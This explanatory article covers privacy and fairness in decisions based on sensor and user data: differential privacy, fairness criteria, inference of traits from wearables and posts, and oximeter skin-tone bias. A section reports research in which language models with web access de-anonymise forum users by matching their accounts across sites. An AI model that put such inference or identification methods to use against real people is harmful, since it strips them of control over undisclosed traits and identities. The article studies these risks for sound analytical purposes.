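# Privacy and Fairness in Decisions Based on Sensor and User-Generated Data

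## What are privacy and fairness when decisions rest on sensor and user-generated data?

Insurers, lenders, aid agencies, online platforms and health services make many decisions about people from data that those people produce incidentally. Some of it is Internet of Things (IoT) data, which comes from sensors in connected devices such as cars, watches, phones, electricity meters and home sensors. The rest is user-generated data, meaning the posts, messages, ratings, searches, and call and payment records that people produce by using services. Such decisions raise worries about privacy, roughly what others may collect, learn and pass on about a person, and about fairness, roughly whether the decisions treat people and groups as they ought to. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, although protecting one often changes the other.

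### From a car to a premium

Suppose an insurer sets a driver's premium partly from telematics, the data a car records and transmits about its travel, such as speed, braking, position and time of day. The data goes to the carmaker, which may sell it, as General Motors did with its customers' driving data. The buyer reduces the data to a few variables, such as hard brakes per hundred miles and the share of trips after midnight. A model that the insurer trained on earlier drivers' logs and claims turns those variables into a risk score, which the insurer converts into a price.

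The driver can lose privacy each time her data changes hands. She may not know that the car transmits anything, or that the carmaker sells the data. Anyone who holds her location data can work out where she sleeps, that she works nights, and that she visits a clinic on Thursdays. Even the finished model can leak private information, because an attacker can sometimes tell whether a person's record was in its training data (membership inference).

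Unfairness can enter in the same way. The sensor may measure some drivers less accurately than others, and the old claims may come mostly from one kind of driver, so the model errs more often on the rest. Driving after midnight may also be a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a protected trait. Protected traits are characteristics, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. If one ethnic group works more night shifts, a surcharge on night driving falls more heavily on that group, even if no one at the insurer looked at ethnicity.

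An application form collects data differently from a car. The applicant knows the questions, answers them once, mostly about herself, and knows what the answers are for. The car records every trip without her being asked, including those her husband and teenage son take when they borrow it. A log first kept to help with breakdowns ends up in a pricing model. She can correct a wrong answer on a form, but she is unlikely to dispute a braking event she never heard of. In the log's favor, it contains some information about how she herself drives, whereas a form usually classifies her by age and postcode.

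Such detail also identifies people. Dwork and Roth (2013) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that three film titles and the approximate dates of viewing can be enough to single someone out. Netflix once published viewing records without names for a competition, and outsiders identified some of the viewers by matching the records with the Internet Movie Database.

### Three senses of privacy

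People who say that the insurer invades the driver's privacy may mean different things. One is that she has no control over how her data is collected and reused. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues, 2023) starts from this sense of privacy, as a right to some control over how others gather and use one's personal data. A carmaker that sells the log without her agreement violates that right even if the buyer never opens the file.

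Privacy concerns may instead be about attribute inference, the prediction of a person's undisclosed trait from other data about that person. Shaham and colleagues give the example of a photo posted for friends, in which ornaments, background and faces can disclose religion, location, gender or race. The user controlled collection by choosing to share the photo, but it still revealed a trait they had not disclosed.

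In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict standard for protection from inference, under which access to a statistical database should not teach anyone anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, gives an example of the difficulty. If a dataset shows that 99 of 100 people in a postal district smoke, anyone who knows that Alice lives there can now guess that she smokes. Cynthia Dwork proved that any release that carries real information will breach Dalenius's standard for some observer with the right background knowledge.

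Dwork's alternative protects people from the effects of being included in a dataset. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurer raises his premium after reading a study showing that smoking causes cancer. His premium would have risen even if he hadn't taken part in the study, so in this sense the study did not violate his privacy. Similarly, an insurer can give every past driver in its training data strong protection of this kind and still feed the log of the driver above into the model, infer that she works nights, and charge her more for it.

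### Differential privacy

Adding people up into totals does not by itself hide anyone. Dwork and Roth ask how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both answers cover a large crowd, and the difference between them is Mr. X's diagnosis. Differential privacy blocks the subtraction by making the answers random. A randomised computation M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

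Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε is the privacy budget. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11 when ε = 0.1, about 2.7 when ε = 1, and about 22,000 when ε = 10, so a setting of 10 guarantees very little privacy. A looser version adds a small term δ to the bound to allow for rare failures of the guarantee.

Stronger privacy reduces accuracy. The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε, so at ε = 0.1 the published count is off by ten on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a group of 5,000 people but makes the count for a group of 20 useless. Much of the conflict between privacy and fairness arises because the same noise distorts the counts of small groups proportionally more.

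In the methods described so far, a trusted party holds the true data and adds noise at the end. Local differential privacy removes the need for that party because each person's device randomises their data before sending it. The oldest method is randomised response, which survey researchers devised for embarrassing questions. Suppose an app wants to know what share of its users visited a mental-health clinic this month. Each phone tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the phone sends the true answer. If it lands heads, the phone tosses again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. The phone therefore sends the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A user who went to the clinic produces a "yes" with probability 3/4 and a user who did not with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. In the general rule taught at the University of Toronto, the phone sends the true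 answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 3/4 when ε = ln 3.

A user can plausibly deny any single "yes", because it may have come from a coin toss. An observer who thought it 10% likely that a certain user had gone to the clinic should raise that estimate only to 25% after a "yes". The overall share can still be estimated. If the true share is p, the expected share of "yes" reports is 1/4 + p/2, so 40% "yes" points to a true share of 30%. With 10,000 phones, the coin tosses give that estimate a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. With 100 phones it is nearly 9 points, so differences an app finds between a small minority and everyone else will often be noise.

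Privacy is harder to guarantee when data is collected continuously, because the privacy budgets of successive readings add up. If the phone answers the same question with fresh coin flips every day for a week, the total budget is 7 ln 3, and the ratio of 3 can grow to 3⁷ = 2,187. A guarantee that sounds strong for one reading may protect little over a year of them, so it is important to know what the stated ε covers. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, published guidelines for evaluating such guarantees. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, but buyers have few standards for checking a vendor's promises.

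### Three fairness criteria and one table

Computer scientists usually define group fairness by comparing some rate between groups. Three definitions recur throughout the literature:

- Demographic parity: the share of favourable decisions is the same in every group.
- Equalized odds: true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in every group.
- Accuracy parity: the model is equally accurate for every group.

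Suppose the insurer offers a discount to drivers who its model predicts will make no claim next year. To keep the sums easy, the numbers below are invented and include far more claims than a real insurer would see. A true positive is a claim-free driver who gets the discount, and a false positive is a driver who gets it and then makes a claim.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 100 | 100 |
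| Claim-free drivers | 80 | 50 |
| ...of whom get the discount | 72 | 45 |
| Drivers who make a claim | 20 | 50 |
| ...of whom get the discount | 8 | 20 |
| Share with the discount | 80% | 65% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 75% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly but misses demographic parity by 15 points and accuracy parity by 9. The insurer could restore demographic parity by giving 15 more drivers in group B a discount, but only 5 claim-free drivers in that group lack one. Even if all 5 received a discount, the other 10 would go to drivers who will make a claim. The false-positive rate in group B would then rise to 60%, which breaks equalized odds, and accuracy there would fall to 70%.

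The reason is that the groups have different base rates, meaning the shares of people who really have the outcome (here 80% and 50% claim-free). When both groups have the same true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, the gap in discounts equals (t − f) times the gap in base rates, or 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. It is zero only if t = f, which makes the decision unrelated to who makes a claim. The gap in accuracy equals (t + f − 1) times the gap in base rates, or 0.3 × 30 = 9 points, and is zero only if t + f = 1. With unequal base rates, a model can therefore meet all three criteria only if t and f are both one half, which is equivalent to tossing a coin. Even a model that made no errors would miss demographic parity by the full 30 points.

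The choice of fairness criterion therefore depends heavily on whether the recorded base rates are accurate. In Watson's criminal justice example, 30% of white and 45% of Black defendants reoffend according to the records. Equalized odds and accuracy parity both rely on such records being correct. Someone who suspects that the police catch one group more often than the other has good reason to distrust both criteria. Demographic parity, which ignores the recorded outcome, then seems less crude.

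Lawyers use the word "fairness" more broadly than computer scientists do. *The unfair side of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Calvi, Malgieri and Kotzinos, 2024) contrasts fairness as a mathematical property with fairness in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, where it covers people's expectations about their data, the exploitation of their vulnerabilities, and the balance of power between them and whoever holds the data. Fairness in this legal sense is close to privacy as control. An insurer with identical error rates in every group might still be unfair in this sense if its customers never expected their cars to send it data.

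### Conflict, alignment or independence

Protecting privacy may reduce fairness, improve it, or leave it unchanged. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taming the Triangle* that the two can conflict when a group is small. A model that fits a small group well has to rely heavily on each member's record, which exposes that member, while differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the model. Privacy and fairness can also conflict without the noise that differential privacy adds. In 2019, users and journalists alleged that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than comparable men. The algorithm did not take gender as an input, which Ferry and colleagues note made the allegation harder to check.

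Privacy and fairness are likely to align when the hidden information is the protected trait itself, because a decision that reveals almost nothing about the trait cannot depend on it much. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) links differential privacy for the sensitive trait to fairness in this way, but says that protecting a person's other data may make fairness worse. In one of the studies that Shaham and colleagues list as "aligned", Lyu and colleagues added noise to the features a model extracts from text and found that bias generally fell.

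Surveys of the field document plenty of work on both sides, but the evidence for independence comes from a single paper. In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the best possible classifier could separate the two outcomes within each group, and how the gap between groups changed as they added noise to the data. In some artificial datasets, the noise made the outcomes harder to separate faster for the worse-off group, so the gap widened. In others, this happened faster for the better-off group, and the gap shrank. On Adult, a standard set of US income records, the gap barely moved when they used sex as the protected trait and six numerical variables.

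The surveys also disagree on how to classify the evidence. Shaham and colleagues count an experiment by Pannekoek and Spigler, also on the Adult dataset, as a case where privacy and fairness align, while Watson cites it as a case where they conflict. In the figures Watson reproduces, an ordinary neural network had a gap of 0.131 between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. With differential privacy at ε = 0.1 the gap was 0.136, a change well within the spread of the results. A fairness constraint alone cut the gap to 0.057, and the constraint together with differential privacy cut it to 0.048, with 83.0% accuracy against 79.3% for the constraint alone. Differential privacy therefore had almost no effect by itself and, if anything, helped a little when combined with the constraint, which fits Shaham and colleagues' reading better than Watson's.

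In *SoK*, a survey of how private training affects groups, Yao and Juarez (2025) attribute much of the apparent contradiction to researchers using different definitions of fairness, privacy mechanisms and experimental set-ups. Many of the studies they reviewed look only at accuracy parity, which the insurer's model above fails while passing equalized odds. They found only one combination of conditions that may be enough to make differential privacy widen the gap between groups: a small training set, and groups whose members lie at very different distances from the model's dividing line between yes and no.

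## What do sensors and posts reveal about protected traits?

A decision can differ by sex, age or disability only if its inputs contain information about those traits. Data from sensors and online accounts contains a lot of it, because people's bodies and daily routines affect the readings whatever the device is for.

### From readings to a trait

The procedure is much the same for every device. An analyst cuts the raw stream into short windows, computes a few numbers (features) from each, and averages them over days or weeks into one description per person. For some people, usually study volunteers, the analyst also knows the trait from a questionnaire or a medical record. A model fitted to these people's data can then estimate the trait for anyone else whose device produces the same kind of readings, without asking them any questions.

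A watch's accelerometer records how the wrist speeds up and slows down. *Estimating Visceral Adiposity from Wrist-Worn Accelerometry* (2025) identifies walking by keeping only the stretches in which the wrist moves strongly enough and the movement repeats at a steady interval. The rhythm and force of the steps then serve as features, and they differ between the sexes. In *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion*, Gabet, Kohn and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,414 adults in Israel, partly on a treadmill at a fixed speed. Women averaged 100.8 steps a minute with a stride (two steps) of 0.99 metres, while men averaged 94.4 steps a minute with a stride of 1.06 metres. Both groups therefore covered about 50 metres a minute, but the women took shorter, more frequent steps.

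The optical sensor on the back of a watch shines light into the skin to measure the pulse wave, the change in blood volume with each heartbeat. Ageing makes arteries less elastic, which alters the wave's shape, as *Physiological Waveform Features Based Aging Clocks Associate with Cardiovascular Disease* explains. In *Vascular age estimation using a consumer wearable sleep tracker*, 160 healthy adults slept wearing an Oura ring and a clinical fingertip sensor. On both devices, the time a pulse takes to rise to its peak correlated with age at more than 0.6. A model estimated age with an average error of 7.3 years using the ring data and 6.3 years using the clinical sensor data.

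Heart rate alone reveals much less, at least over short periods. Brag (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction*, estimated the ages of 906 surgical patients from ten-second recordings. Estimates from heart rate alone were off by an average of 11.8 years, compared with 11.9 for giving everyone the average age. Using the shape of the pulse wave cut the error to 9.3 years. Heart rate data can reveal much more about age when collected over a month. Brag cites a result from Apple, whose researchers achieved an average error of 6.1 years using only heart rate and its variability, with statistics from 30 days of wear.

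Inferring traits from location logs takes less modelling. An analyst can use a log to find where someone sleeps, then roughly estimate their income and ethnicity from census figures for that neighbourhood. Regular stops at a mosque suggest that the person is Muslim.

An electricity meter measures a whole household's consumption, so its readings mostly provide information about the occupants as a group. If consumption stays flat from nine to five on weekdays, the occupants are probably out at work or school. If it rises before dawn for one month of the year, they may be keeping Ramadan. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) describes one study that computed more than 88 features from the readings, such as totals, ratios and timings, and kept those most closely related to the occupants' characteristics. Another study used a neural network that learned patterns within and between days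 automatically, and it performed better than the traditional methods.

It is less clear how much meters reveal in practice. *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (2024) lists the secrets that earlier papers consider detectable in electricity data. It cites six papers for the number of occupants, two for beliefs and only one for employment status, but these counts don't show how accurately each can be detected. Models that infer such traits need labelled data, which is becoming easier to get. *Residential Electricity Consumption Dataset for Sri Lanka (RECON-SL)* (2026) pairs meter readings with survey answers on age group, gender, income, education and employment. Its creators removed anything that could identify the households. This protects the volunteers, but someone could still fit a model to their data and use it to infer other customers' traits.

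### Google's SensorFM

Collecting labelled data from volunteers is expensive, so researchers increasingly train models on unlabelled readings first. The largest example is SensorFM, which Google researchers presented in May 2026. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten weeks of data from each of five million people who wore a Fitbit or a Pixel Watch. It gives the total as both more than one trillion minutes and two billion hours. Two billion hours is only 120 billion minutes, so the larger figure presumably counts simultaneous signals separately.

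For every minute of the day, the model receives up to 34 measurements from five sensors, including heart rate, skin temperature, steps and sleep stage. In training, the researchers hid parts of each day and the model learned to fill them in. This requires no labels, but to do it well, the model has to learn how people's bodies and routines differ. It then summarises the data in an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects what it has learned.

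The researchers then froze the model and applied it to data from 13,985 volunteers in three US studies. They condensed each volunteer's embeddings to 50 numbers and fitted a linear formula for each of 35 prediction tasks, covering heart disease, metabolism, mental health, sleep, lifestyle and four demographic traits. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true values for the four demographic traits, where 1 would be perfect. The smallest version of SensorFM has roughly a thousandth of the largest version's parameters and was trained on data from a thousandth as many wearers.

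| Trait | Conventional features | Smallest SensorFM | Largest SensorFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.662 | 0.716 | 0.920 |
| Body-mass index | 0.441 | 0.445 | 0.809 |
| Weight | 0.460 | 0.362 | 0.809 |
| Height | 0.409 | 0.485 | 0.675 |

The largest model's average error for age was 3.9 years. Sex was not among the 35 tasks, although the researchers report that a map of the embeddings shows clear patterns by gender. Apple's researchers did test predicting sex in *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023), and reached an AUC of about 0.99 from the optical pulse signal. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the trait than to a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

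SensorFM's other tasks include predicting several things that people might not want to tell an insurer or employer. The AUC was 0.912 for having a job, 0.870 for smoking, 0.819 for taking medication for depression or anxiety, 0.753 for having a disability, and 0.814 for being on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), also from Apple, used the pulse signal to identify heart failure, with an AUC of about 0.88 for both men and women.

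Narayanswamy and colleagues also gave the formulas each person's age, sex, body-mass index and race as extra inputs. These helped the largest model the least, or tied for the least, on 29 of the 31 tasks they tabulate. (They give the count as 33 of 35, which seems to include the four demographic tasks.) For a standard depression score, the added traits raised the correlation by 0.068 with the smallest model and by 0.009 with the largest. The researchers suggest that the largest model had already learned these traits through large-scale training.

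That is very likely right for age, given the correlation of 0.92. The evidence for sex and race is more indirect, because any improvement in predicting depression leaves less for an extra input to add. The embeddings probably don't contain demographic traits in full, though. One task is to predict a 30-year heart disease risk score whose formula includes such traits, and adding them still raised the largest model's correlation from 0.714 to 0.756.

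### Sex and age from a walk

Some sensors don't need to be worn. *BCG-FM* (2026), a model from the bed-sensor company Eight Sleep, estimates age from the heart signals of people lying in bed, with an average error of 3.3 years. Gabet and colleagues used a single depth camera to track the positions of people's joints as they walked, stood up from a chair or tried to keep their balance. Their model distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.99, and its age estimates correlated with true age at 0.69 for men and 0.68 for women.

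Predicting sex hardly requires a sophisticated model. Conventional measures such as cadence and stride length already gave an AUC of 0.963, and a camera that records the joints also records body proportions. Age is harder to predict, and the conventional measures reached correlations of only about 0.5. From the recordings, the model also predicted 1,980 of 3,210 health and lifestyle measures better than chance, and it could partly predict whether someone took antidepressants.

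Li, Elgendi and colleagues (2025), in *Gait-Based Soft Biometric Estimation Using Wearable Inertial Sensing*, used data from motion sensors on a waist belt, which is closer to what a phone in a pocket records. They analyzed five seconds of each recorded walk from 80 people aged 5 to 44, half of them female. The best model identified sex fairly reliably, getting it right 88.9% of the time, but estimated age only roughly. Its average error was 6.6 years, while guessing the middle of the age range for everyone would give an error of roughly ten.

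### From Likes to names

*Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes an early study of online behaviour in which Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) recorded which Facebook users had liked which of 55,000 items, condensed this table to 100 numbers per user, and used those numbers to predict a range of personal characteristics. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) applied an established method of this kind to 2,623 Americans whose incomes were representative of the country. Likes and status updates predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43. That accounts for about 18% of the variation in income, so the predictions provide some information about groups of users but little about any individual.

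People's writing can also reveal traits they don't mention. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a study of 71,000 blogs that inferred the bloggers' age and gender partly from function words such as "the" and "of", which writers rarely choose deliberately.

All these methods needed a training set of users whose traits the researchers already knew. Large language models do not need one, because they can read posts and draw conclusions much as a person would. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that such models could infer location, occupation and income from posts on the discussion site Reddit. According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), the models rely on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, and the main change is that using those clues has become cheap.

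Lermen and colleagues then tested whether language models can identify anonymous users. Identifying a user would reveal far more than inferring a single trait, since a real name often leads to a photograph, a career history and an approximate age. To check the answers, they used accounts whose owners they could already identify and removed the direct identifiers. In one experiment, they matched profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network, with accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. In two others, they split each Reddit user's activity into two halves and tried to match the halves.

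Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right, and recall is the share of all possible matches that the system finds. The table shows recall when the system is selective enough to reach 99% precision. The older method is adapted from the one used to identify Netflix viewers.

| Task | Candidate accounts | Recall with language models | Recall with older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
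| Same Reddit user in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Same Reddit user before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | near 0% |

The film experiment went poorly because the system was given only opinions about films, and for about half the users, only one film appeared in both halves. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users with one shared film to 48.1% for those with ten or more.

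The researchers also gave language models access to the web and asked them to name 338 Hacker News users from descriptions without direct identifiers. The models named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. A smaller test involved 33 scientists who were meant to be anonymous. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with them after removing some details. The system named 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged 9 of those names to be right.

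### Volunteers, populations and single people

Most of these scores come from testing a model on people who resemble those it learned from, and errors can be much larger for other people. Brag reports on a model that other researchers had trained to estimate age from the pulse waves of 212,231 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. On the surgical patients in Seoul, the model's average error was 11.5 years, barely better than giving everyone the average age. It placed all of them between 38 and 67, although their real ages ran from 18 to 92. Anaesthesia changes the pulse wave, so this was a hard test, but Apple's 2.43-year error for its own study participants doesn't carry over to everyone.

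The same caution applies to SensorFM and to the gait results. SensorFM's 13,985 volunteers were Fitbit users in the US, 79% of them white and only 19 of them aged 80 or over. Gabet and colleagues studied generally healthy adults of mostly Ashkenazi Jewish descent. However, a company that knows the ages of some of its customers can refit a model to them, so these limits protect privacy less than they may seem to. When Brag refitted the Biobank model to the surgical patients, the error fell to 9.7 years.

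Deanonymization has a similar problem. People who link their Hacker News account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying very hard to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that recall would probably be lower for people who are, but argue that precision should hold up. However, in their main tests every account had a match among the candidates, which would rarely be true in practice. They estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. Among a million accounts, that would mean finding 9 of the 100 real matches and making only one mistake. They tested 5,000 accounts without a match, which is far too few to establish an error rate that low.

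Even a score that remains predictive in the population may reveal little about one person. Of the SensorFM volunteers who answered the question, 17.2% reported a disability. If the model's scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.753 allows a cut-off that flags about 69% of disabled people and 31% of everyone else. Among 1,000 such volunteers, it would flag 119 of the 172 who have a disability and 257 of the 828 who do not. A flagged person would therefore have a 32% chance of being disabled, compared with 17% for the whole group.

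This harms privacy in two ways. The 119 have lost control of information they may have chosen not to disclose. The 257 are under a false suspicion that they probably don't know about and so cannot correct.

A prediction can lead to unfair treatment of a group even if it is unreliable for individuals. If an insurer charged everyone above the cut-off more, disabled people would be more than twice as likely as others to pay the higher price. This could happen even if the insurer did not try to predict disability. If disabled customers had made more claims in the past, the pricing model could use their patterns of movement, sleep and heart rate as proxies for disability, as it can use night driving as a proxy for ethnicity.

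## Whose data is missing or mismeasured?

Data can represent some groups better than others, as with SensorFM's mostly white volunteers. This can happen in three ways. A sensor may measure some bodies less accurately than others, some people may own no device, and some may refuse to share their data or later ask for its deletion. A more accurate sensor would not add data from people who own no device, and giving them one would not help if they refused to share their data. Refusal is the only one of the three in which the error results from people protecting their privacy.

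### Skin pigment and movement

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, and that blood absorbs some of the light from a watch's optical sensor. The watch counts the resulting dips in the returning light to measure heart rate. Most watches use green light, which the skin pigment melanin absorbs strongly. Darker skin therefore returns a weaker signal, and the same amount of noise distorts it more.

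Movement adds noise by shifting the sensor against the skin and moving blood around in the wrist. This often happens at the pace of the person's steps, so a runner taking 160 steps a minute can produce what looks like a pulse of 160. *Investigating Sources of Inaccuracy in Wearable Optical Heart Rate Sensors* (Bent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) compared wearables with an electrocardiogram in 53 people of varied skin tones. It found that errors were about 30% higher during activity than at rest, with no significant difference between skin tones. For heart rate, movement is probably a bigger problem than skin tone, although 53 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of pigment.

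The evidence of bias is much stronger for pulse oximeters, which estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. An oximeter usually clips to a fingertip and uses two colours, because blood low in oxygen absorbs more red light and less infrared. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, and then compares the results:

R = (pulsing red / steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared / steady infrared).

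A formula fitted to measurements on volunteers converts R into a percentage. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25R, so R = 0.5 gives 97.5% and R = 1 gives 85%. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes experiments on live pigs in which skin pigment weakened the response of red light to changes in oxygen, even though in theory pigment cancels out because it dims the pulsing and steady light equally. If blood at 85% then gives an R of 0.9 instead of 1, the device reads 87.5%, and the overestimate grows as oxygen falls further.

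One likely cause is that the LEDs in an oximeter emit a band of colours, some of which melanin absorbs more than others. The light that reaches the blood then differs from the light the manufacturer used to fit the formula. A pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, supports this explanation. As oxygen fell, LED oximeters read progressively higher on dark skin than on light skin. A prototype that used lasers, which emit almost a single colour, showed almost no difference.

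This error is dangerous because a patient whose reading is too high seems healthier than they are. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues studied hospital patients whose oximeters showed oxygen saturation of 92 to 96%. Blood tests showed that the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, uses these figures to warn that hospitals may discharge Black patients who need oxygen.

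Race is only a rough guide to skin colour, so researchers have started to measure skin colour directly. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* measured it in 903 intensive-care patients in England and compared five home oximeters with blood tests, using 11,018 pairs of readings. All five overestimated oxygen when it was low. This error already hides illness, and any overestimate caused by skin pigment would add to it.

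In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing oximeters on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. Two people are too few to detect a bias of a few percentage points, and manufacturers did not have to follow the recommendation. Sleep Review describes a study that searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance.

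The FDA published a draft replacement for its pulse oximeter guidance in January 2025. According to Healthcare Dive, the draft recommends at least 150 participants in three skin-tone groups, with at least a quarter of them in each. Almost two years later, it is still a draft. The agency listed pulse oximeters only as "under construction" in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. For fiscal 2027, it made the final version a second-tier priority, to be published if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

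Even the final version would not bind manufacturers. Undark (2025) adds that it would not apply to oximeters sold as general wellness products, which include many watches and rings. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* followed the FDA's existing rules, but concluded from the variation between participants that accuracy on darker skin needed further testing.

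### Models that detect some people's symptoms better

Differences in how people move can also cause unequal errors. Freezing of gait, a symptom of Parkinson's disease, briefly stops people from stepping forward and often makes them fall. Doctors rarely see it during a short appointment, so researchers train models to detect it from motion sensors on the leg or lower back. In *Evidence for Phenotype-Driven Disparities in Freezing of Gait Detection*, Odonga, Esper and colleagues (2025) tested such models on data from 145 patients, 31% of them women.

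They measured fairness with ratios, dividing the lower group's rate by the higher group's, so 1 means equality. They used 0.8 as the minimum, following a rule of thumb from US employment law. The table gives average demographic parity ratios for the three models they trained from scratch.

| Trait | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Age | 0.46 | 0.49 |
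| Disease duration | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The equalized odds ratio is the lower of the ratios for true-positive and false-positive rates. It averaged below 0.42 for all three traits.

These ratios probably exaggerate the unfairness. As in the insurance example, unequal base rates may explain part of the gap in demographic parity, since people who have had Parkinson's for longer may really freeze more often. False-positive rates of 1% and 3% give a ratio of 0.33, although both are low. Chance also lowers the averages, because each ratio divides the smaller rate by the larger and so can't exceed 1. One of the four datasets has only ten patients, three of them women, and the researchers divided it into three test sets. Groups that small would often have ratios well below 1 even if patients were assigned to them at random.

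The difference in detection between two forms of freezing is more convincing. In tremulous freezing the legs tremble, while in akinetic freezing they hardly move. About 82% of the freezing in the data was tremulous, and the models' detection rates for the two forms differed by 12 to 23 percentage points on average. Different base rates can't explain this gap, because the comparison includes only real freezes.

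Standard corrections did little to improve fairness. Using a separate decision threshold for each group raised the equalized odds ratio by 0.063 but lowered the demographic parity ratio by 0.126. Training a model to keep a second network from identifying the group changed little. For the two neural networks, pretraining on patients from other sites raised the two ratios by 0.045 and 0.037 and slightly improved detection.

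A model pretrained on movement data from 29,307 Americans produced the largest improvement in demographic parity, 0.159. On one dataset, its demographic parity exceeded 0.8 for sex, age, disease duration and form of freezing. However, it detected freezing less accurately than a conventional network, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.558 compared with 0.722. Some of the parity may therefore have come from the model's alarms being less closely related to real freezing.

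### FairTune's claim and its results

*FairTune* (Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for heart rate. The researchers took a model pretrained on optical pulse signals from intensive-care patients, trained it further on one dataset and tested it on another. The datasets came from wrist sensors (DaLiA), a phone camera (BUT-PPG) and intensive-care monitors (MIMIC).

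The researchers tried three corrections. Reweighting draws more training examples from the smaller sex group, GroupDRO draws more from the group with the larger error, and adversarial training penalises the model if its internal representation reveals a person's sex. They write that these methods "consistently reduced fairness gaps" across all transfers between datasets. The table shows the gap between men's and women's average errors, in beats per minute.

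| Trained on → tested on | No correction | Reweighting | GroupDRO | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaLiA → BUT-PPG | 2.36 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC → BUT-PPG | 4.93 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 4.85 |
| BUT-PPG → DaLiA | 6.99 | 6.86 | 7.12 | 7.15 |
| MIMIC → DaLiA | 6.75 | 7.59 | 7.33 | 8.01 |
| DaLiA → MIMIC | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| BUT-PPG → MIMIC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.90 | 0.89 |

The claim is wrong because the gap grew in 11 of the 18 comparisons. It shrank in all six tests on BUT-PPG, the smallest dataset, but in only one of the other 12, by just 0.13 beats.

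The gap between groups can also shrink while the model gets worse for everyone. In the move from MIMIC to BUT-PPG, GroupDRO cut the gap from 4.93 to 2.03, but average error rose from 16 to 36 beats per minute for men and from 21 to 38 for women. Half of the women's heart rates in BUT-PPG were between 70 and 83, so guessing 76 every time would almost certainly have been more accurate.

The corrections worked better when Panchumarthi and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset. The gap then shrank in seven of nine comparisons. On DaLiA, reweighting reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.30 beats without increasing the overall error. But several of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

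Few researchers who work on wearables compare performance across a trait such as age, sex or weight. Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *(Un)fair devices*, a review they have since updated, searched a leading journal of wearable and mobile computing for papers from 2018 to 2025. Only 89 of the 957 papers they retrieved (9%) made such a comparison, and those 89 were about 5% of everything the journal published. Three-quarters of the 89 reported no attempt to reduce bias.

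Many papers don't describe their participants well enough for readers to check whose data is missing. Only about one in ten mentioned race, and in those papers 89% of participants were white on average. Fewer than four in ten reported age, and the mean age in those was 34. Fall detectors are particularly worrying because developers often test them on young people who pretend to fall, then sell the devices for use by older people.

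### People without a device

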